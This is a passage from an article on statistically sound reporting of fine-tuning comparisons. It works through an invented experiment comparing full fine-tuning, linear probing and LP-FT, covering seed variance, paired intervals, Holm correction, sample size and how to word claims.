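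- Every run's score, with a label for runs that share a checkpoint or training sample. For two methods, five runs each and four test sets, that is only 40 numbers.
- The tuning budget for each method: the settings searched, their ranges, the number of configurations and the number of seeds per configuration. If a competitor's score comes from another paper, the table should mark it.
- The data used to choose hyperparameters and stopping points, and whether any of it came from the test source.
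- The difference between the methods with its interval, the method used to calculate the interval, and any correction for multiple comparisons.
- Separate results for each shift, even if the paper also gives an average.
- Failed runs, with the definition of failure, the number of failures for each method, and results with and without them.

The item on selection data matters because validation can fail without any sign in the final scores. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also describes a hyperparameter search on a second model, using a small set of held-out examples. On images of product defects, the search picked a configuration that scored 13.7 on the held-out examples, compared with 2.8 for a control. On the test set, the chosen configuration scored only 3.7, while an untuned one scored 5.6. The untuned configuration also did better on two other datasets out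 of nine. The paper discloses that each chosen configuration's test score was the better of two evaluations, so these scores may be slightly too high.

The same paper reports a missing run well. One LoRA file was damaged, so LoRA's average on one dataset covers two seeds instead of three, and a note under the table explains why. The damage probably had nothing to do with LoRA, but without the note, readers would assume that every average covers the same seeds.

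### When repeated runs take too much computation

The usual objection to these standards is that training large models several times takes too much computation. This objection is serious for pretraining and for fine-tuning the largest models. A strict rule of five runs would exclude many laboratories or push them towards smaller models that fewer people use.

The objection is weaker for many adaptation experiments. At the training speeds that Dalal and colleagues report, five runs of each of their two methods take about 40 hours on four graphics cards. Researchers often spend far more runs on tuning than repeats would need. In the soft-prompting paper, trying six LoRA ranks on 20 datasets took 120 training runs. Running two more seeds of the best rank on each dataset would have taken 40 more runs.

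When researchers can't repeat every method with several seeds, they can repeat only the comparison that supports the main claim. In the robot study, five seeds for all nine methods would have required 45 runs, while five seeds for two methods required 10. Researchers should choose the comparison before seeing the results, and it should match the claim. Repeating the new method and its base method shows whether the additions help. A claim to beat all existing methods also requires repeating the strongest competitor.

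Repeating the experiment on a subset of datasets can also help, especially if the subset covers different kinds of data. The nine datasets in the soft-prompting study include at least one from each of the benchmark's seven categories. The noise varies greatly among them, so an SD from these nine can't simply be applied to the other eleven.

Repeating runs on a smaller model can reveal bugs and unstable training recipes using little compute, but the spread across those runs may not apply to the large model. In Jordan's experiments, for example, the larger BERT had about ten times the true SD of the smaller one.

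To save computation while testing every model under 135 conditions, Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each question set. This makes test-set noise about 2.2 times as large as with all the questions. Using fewer questions may be sensible for finding distortions that reduce accuracy by 30 points, but not for ranking severity levels.

If researchers can't repeat the training runs, their claim can only be about the two trained models, and they should state that limit as clearly in the abstract as in the appendix.

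## A comparison worked through from raw scores to a written claim

All the scores in this section are invented to imitate a small but fairly careful experiment. A team adapts one checkpoint to an image classification task by full fine-tuning (FT), linear probing (LP) and LP-FT, using the same training set for every run. The team tunes each method with the same number of trials on ID validation data, then trains each with the same five new seeds. It scores every resulting network on one ID test set and two shifted test sets.

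Before training, the team writes down four comparisons. In distribution and under mild shift, it will compare LP-FT with full fine-tuning, since earlier work suggests that full fine-tuning is stronger there than linear probing, the other older method. Under severe shift, it expects linear probing to be stronger, so it will compare linear probing with full fine-tuning and LP-FT with linear probing. The team also sets 1 point as the smallest difference that would matter to a user. It chooses a paired analysis because full fine-tuning and the second stage of LP-FT use the same order of training examples for each seed.

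These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Test set | Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID | FT | 94.8 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| ID | LP | 92.0 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| ID | LP-FT | 95.0 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Mild shift | FT | 84.0 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Mild shift | LP | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
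| Mild shift | LP-FT | 84.9 | 85.3 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Severe shift | FT | 58 | 64 | 55 | 62 | 61 |
| Severe shift | LP | 64.8 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| Severe shift | LP-FT | 67 | 64 | 69 | 60 | 70 |

### The results table

Take LP-FT and full fine-tuning under mild shift. Subtracting seed by seed gives differences of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.6. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.40, so the SD is $\sqrt{0.40/4}$, or 0.32, and the standard error is $0.32/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.14. Multiplying by 2.78, the $t$ value for five pairs, gives a 95% interval of 0.6 ± 0.39. The same steps produce the other intervals in the table that the team would publish:

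| Test set | FT | LP | LP-FT | Planned comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID | 95.0 (0.16) | 92.0 (0.07) | 95.2 (0.20) | LP-FT minus FT | 0.2 (0.11 to 0.29) |
| Mild shift | 84.4 (0.63) | 83.0 (0.07) | 85.0 (0.57) | LP-FT minus FT | 0.6 (0.21 to 0.99) |
| Severe shift | 60.0 (3.54) | 65.0 (0.16) | 66.0 (4.06) | LP minus FT | 5.0 (0.7 to 9.3) |
| Severe shift | | | | LP-FT minus LP | 1.0 (−4.2 to 6.2) |

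*Mean accuracy in per cent, with the SD across five shared seeds in brackets (dividing by the number of runs minus one). One checkpoint, one training set. Paired $t$ intervals, not corrected for multiple comparisons.*

The standard deviation across seeds for full fine-tuning is 22 times as large under severe shift as in distribution. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which tests probes for estimating uncertainty, also found more variance between seeds under larger shifts. Linear probing scores barely vary between seeds on any of the tests, as expected when every run uses the same training examples.

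In distribution, LP-FT and full fine-tuning have overlapping SDs, yet LP-FT is ahead on all five seeds and the paired interval excludes zero.

LP-FT is probably slightly better than full fine-tuning on these two tests, but the difference is too small to matter by the team's own standard. For an equivalence test, the 90% intervals for LP-FT's advantage are 0.13 to 0.27 points in distribution and 0.30 to 0.90 points under mild shift, both inside the 1-point margin.

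### When pairing makes the interval wider

Under severe shift, LP-FT leads full fine-tuning by 6.0 points, and linear probing leads full fine-tuning by 5.0. The paired interval for LP-FT's lead runs from −2.4 to 14.4, which includes zero, while the interval for linear probing's lead excludes it. LP-FT and full fine-tuning both vary a lot between seeds, and in this sample they tend to vary in opposite directions, so the seed-by-seed differences are widely spread: 9, 0, 14, −2 and 9.

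Sharma converts the gain or loss from pairing into an effective number of runs. For LP-FT minus full fine-tuning, the calculation gives:

| Test set | Correlation across seeds | Paired interval | Independent (Welch) interval | Independent runs per method with the same variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID | 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.29 | −0.07 to 0.47 | 65 |
| Mild shift | 0.87 | 0.21 to 0.99 | −0.28 to 1.48 | 36 |
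| Severe shift | −0.57 | −2.4 to 14.4 | 0.4 to 11.6 | 3 |

Someone who picked the narrower interval in each row could report three significant results. The team planned a paired analysis, so it has to report the paired interval under severe shift too. The negative correlation may well be due to chance, since an approximate 95% interval for it runs from −0.97 to 0.62.

### Correcting for four comparisons

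Holm's procedure gives these results for the four planned comparisons:

| Comparison | $p$-value | Holm threshold | Significant after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LP-FT minus FT, ID | 0.003 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| LP-FT minus FT, mild shift | 0.013 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| LP minus FT, severe shift | 0.032 | 0.025 | No |
| LP-FT minus LP, severe shift | 0.62 | Not reached | No |

The largest difference therefore fails after correction, although its uncorrected interval excludes zero. The 5.0-point lead is still the best estimate, and linear probing won on all five seeds, but the evidence is weaker than the uncorrected interval suggests.

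The outcome also depends on which comparisons the team includes. Three methods and three test sets allow nine pairwise comparisons. If the team had planned all nine, LP-FT's lead under mild shift would also narrowly fail, with a $p$-value of 0.0132 against a threshold of 0.0125. The team has to fix the list before it knows the results, because otherwise it could drop comparisons until the result it wants passes.

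*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows which results had this protection. The paper tests changes to the reinforcement learning of language models and labels each claim as primary (planned, with a Holm correction), secondary (planned, uncorrected) or exploratory (not planned). Under that scheme, the four comparisons above are primary, and LP-FT's 6.0-point lead over full fine-tuning under severe shift is exploratory.

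Leaving intervals uncorrected is acceptable if the write-up explains how to read them. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also uses five fine-tuning seeds and uncorrected $t$ intervals. It tells readers not to treat a narrow interval for one item as a significant result by itself, because the paper's claims are about whether an effect appears across many items.

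A stricter rule would reject every claim of improvement here. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, allows a claim of significant improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives $p$ below 0.05. In one experiment, a text classifier gained 1.03 points over three seeds. Welch's test gave $p = 0.003$, but the sign-flip test gave 0.24, so the rule blocked the claim.

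Du expects the rule to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds. But a sign-flip test on exactly five pairs can't reach the 5% level, so under the rule the team couldn't claim that full fine-tuning beats linear probing in distribution, where it leads by 2.8 to 3.2 points on every seed. That seems too strict. The $t$ intervals are reasonable as long as the write-up mentions that they assume roughly normal differences.

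### A tie that hides a reversal

Averaged over the three test sets, full fine-tuning scores 79.8% and linear probing 80.0%. The paired interval for this 0.2-point difference is −1.5 to 1.9. From the averages alone, a reader would conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

Full fine-tuning is 3.0 points ahead of linear probing in distribution and 1.4 ahead under mild shift, but 5.0 behind under severe shift. The two methods tie only because the average weights the three test sets equally. For a user whose data mix mild and severe shift, linear probing has the higher expected accuracy once more than about 22% of the data are severely shifted.

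In *Position*, Oh (2026) proposes three checks for a method that ranks first on average. Its lead should be large compared with how much the lead varies between tasks, it should win on most tasks, and the ranking should not change when a few tasks are removed. On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one check.

Linear probing's 0.2-point lead fails the first two checks because linear probing wins on only one of the three test sets and the lead is only 0.05 times its SD across them. The lead passes the third check, but any lead would with only three test sets. Oh's threshold flags a ranking that reverses after removing at most a fifth of the tasks, and removing even one of three test sets removes a third.

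LP-FT passes all three checks against linear probing, since its mean is higher on every test set. But the checks use one score per method and task, so they can't detect seed noise, the main problem with that comparison under severe shift.

### What three seeds would have shown

Suppose the team could afford only three seeds. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, and under severe shift they give these average leads of LP-FT over linear probing:

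| Seeds | LP-FT minus LP | Seeds | LP-FT minus LP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.7 | 1, 4, 5 | 0.7 |
| 1, 2, 4 | −1.4 | 2, 3, 4 | −0.8 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2.0 | 2, 3, 5 | 2.6 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.4 | 2, 4, 5 | −0.4 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3.8 | 3, 4, 5 | 1.3 |

Linear probing is ahead in three of the ten three-seed subsets, those that include both seed 2 and seed 4. With seeds 1, 3 and 5, the 95% interval for LP-FT's lead is 0.1 to 7.4, so a paper based on those three runs could have reported a significant win.

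The ten subsets overlap, so three in ten isn't a proper estimate of how often three new seeds would reverse the order. If the true lead is 1.0 point and the differences are normally distributed with the observed SD of 4.16, the reversal formula gives a 34% chance of reversal.

### How many more runs

More runs could settle whether LP-FT or linear probing is better under severe shift, but the number depends on how small a difference matters. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* uses the standard formula for pairs. For 80% power at the 5% level, detecting a 1-point difference takes

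$$\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 4.16}{1}\right)^2 \approx 136$$

pairs of new runs, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 34. An exact calculation with the $t$-distribution adds about two pairs to each. The 1-point target is the margin in the team's plan, which happens to equal the observed lead.

Five differences give a poor estimate of the SD, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 12.0 points. The number of pairs needed, estimated at 34, could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 280. Knopov and Shvai recommend planning with the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval for the variance, which raises the estimate to 83 pairs.

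The team can skip many of these runs because almost all the variation comes from LP-FT. Five new runs of linear probing would estimate its mean with a standard error of 0.07 points. If the follow-up plan specifies an independent comparison, about 40 runs (35 of LP-FT and five of linear probing) would have the same power to detect a 2-point difference as 36 pairs, which take 72 runs.

Another option is to aim for a precise estimate instead of running a test. Penn State's *Sample Size Determination* describes choosing the sample size from the largest acceptable margin of error. An interval of ±2 points would take about 20 pairs if the SD is right.

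LP-FT is the natural choice for someone who rarely expects severe shift, because it beats linear probing by 3.2 points in distribution and 2.0 under mild shift, and both intervals are well above zero. Someone who often expects severe shift and will train only one model may prefer linear probing, because its scores stayed between 64.8 and 65.2%, while LP-FT's ranged from 60 to 70%.

A different checkpoint might change the seed SD as well as the means. When Yang and Park varied the fine-tuning seed, only checkpoints of borderline quality gave very different results across seeds. The SD of 4.06 for LP-FT may therefore reflect this checkpoint as much as the method.

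### A justified claim

*Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (Anand, 2026) is a good example of how to limit a claim. Anand compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of storage among a language model's weight matrices. One search method improved text prediction on all ten seeds, for both news articles and film reviews. Anand states that the intervals describe the randomness of the search for one model and fixed texts. The compressed model answered 156 of 400 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 163 for the standard version, and Anand claims no gain in task accuracy.

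A written claim about an unsettled comparison can be short. In *SLIC* (2026), which fine-tunes small language models to optimise analog circuits, one variant did significantly worse than another in distribution but had a higher mean out of distribution. The paper states that the higher mean "does not establish a statistically significant difference".

A claim should also include what was held equal in the comparison. In the study by Singh and colleagues, one reward scheme led the baseline by 1.5 points when both had received the same number of training updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points when both had generated the same number of tokens.

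For the invented experiment, the team could write:

> We compared three adaptation methods on one checkpoint and one training set, using the same five seeds and the same number of tuning trials for each. LP-FT was more accurate than full fine-tuning by 0.2 points in distribution (95% paired interval 0.11 to 0.29) and by 0.6 points under mild shift (0.21 to 0.99). Both differences are below the 1-point threshold we had set for practical importance. Under severe shift, linear probing averaged 5.0 points more than full fine-tuning (0.7 to 9.3), but this difference was not significant after Holm correction for our four planned comparisons. LP-FT averaged 1.0 point more than linear probing (−4.2 to 6.2), so we can't say which is better under severe shift. The intervals are uncorrected and do not account for variation across checkpoints, training samples or test examples.

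An abstract has less room, but it should still mention that the comparison used a single checkpoint and that the result under severe shift was undecided. "LP-FT had the highest mean accuracy on all three test sets" is true, but many readers would take it to mean that LP-FT was shown to be the best method under severe shift.

### An overstated claim

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), the instructions for grading a paper's claims call one overstated if "the results support only a weaker or narrower version". By that definition, this paragraph about the same data contains six overstatements, marked with letters:

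> LP-FT is the most robust way to adapt pretrained networks (a). It is substantially better than full fine-tuning in distribution, with p = 0.003 (b), and it consistently outperforms linear probing under distribution shift (c). It also beats full fine-tuning by a significant 6 points under severe shift (d). The two older methods are equally robust, averaging 79.8% and 80.0% (e), although we can be 97% certain that linear probing is better under severe shift (f).

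| Mark | Error |
| --- | --- |
| a | The experiment covers three methods, one checkpoint and one task. |
| b | The difference is 0.2 points, well inside the 1-point margin. A small $p$-value doesn't make it substantial. |
| c | This is true under mild shift. Under severe shift, LP-FT lost to linear probing on two of the five seeds, and the interval runs from −4.2 to 6.2. |
| d | The planned paired interval includes zero. Only the independent analysis, chosen afterwards, makes the result significant, and the comparison wasn't one of the four in the plan. |
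| e | The average hides a 3.0-point lead for full fine-tuning in distribution and a 5.0-point lead for linear probing under severe shift. |
| f | The 97% comes from subtracting the $p$-value of 0.032 from 1, but a $p$-value isn't the probability that the methods are equal. The result also fails the Holm correction. |

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that errors b and f are common even among people with advanced statistical training. It also found that people often misread confidence intervals in a similar way. Here, the mistake would be to say that the true difference has a 95% probability of lying between 0.7 and 9.3 points.
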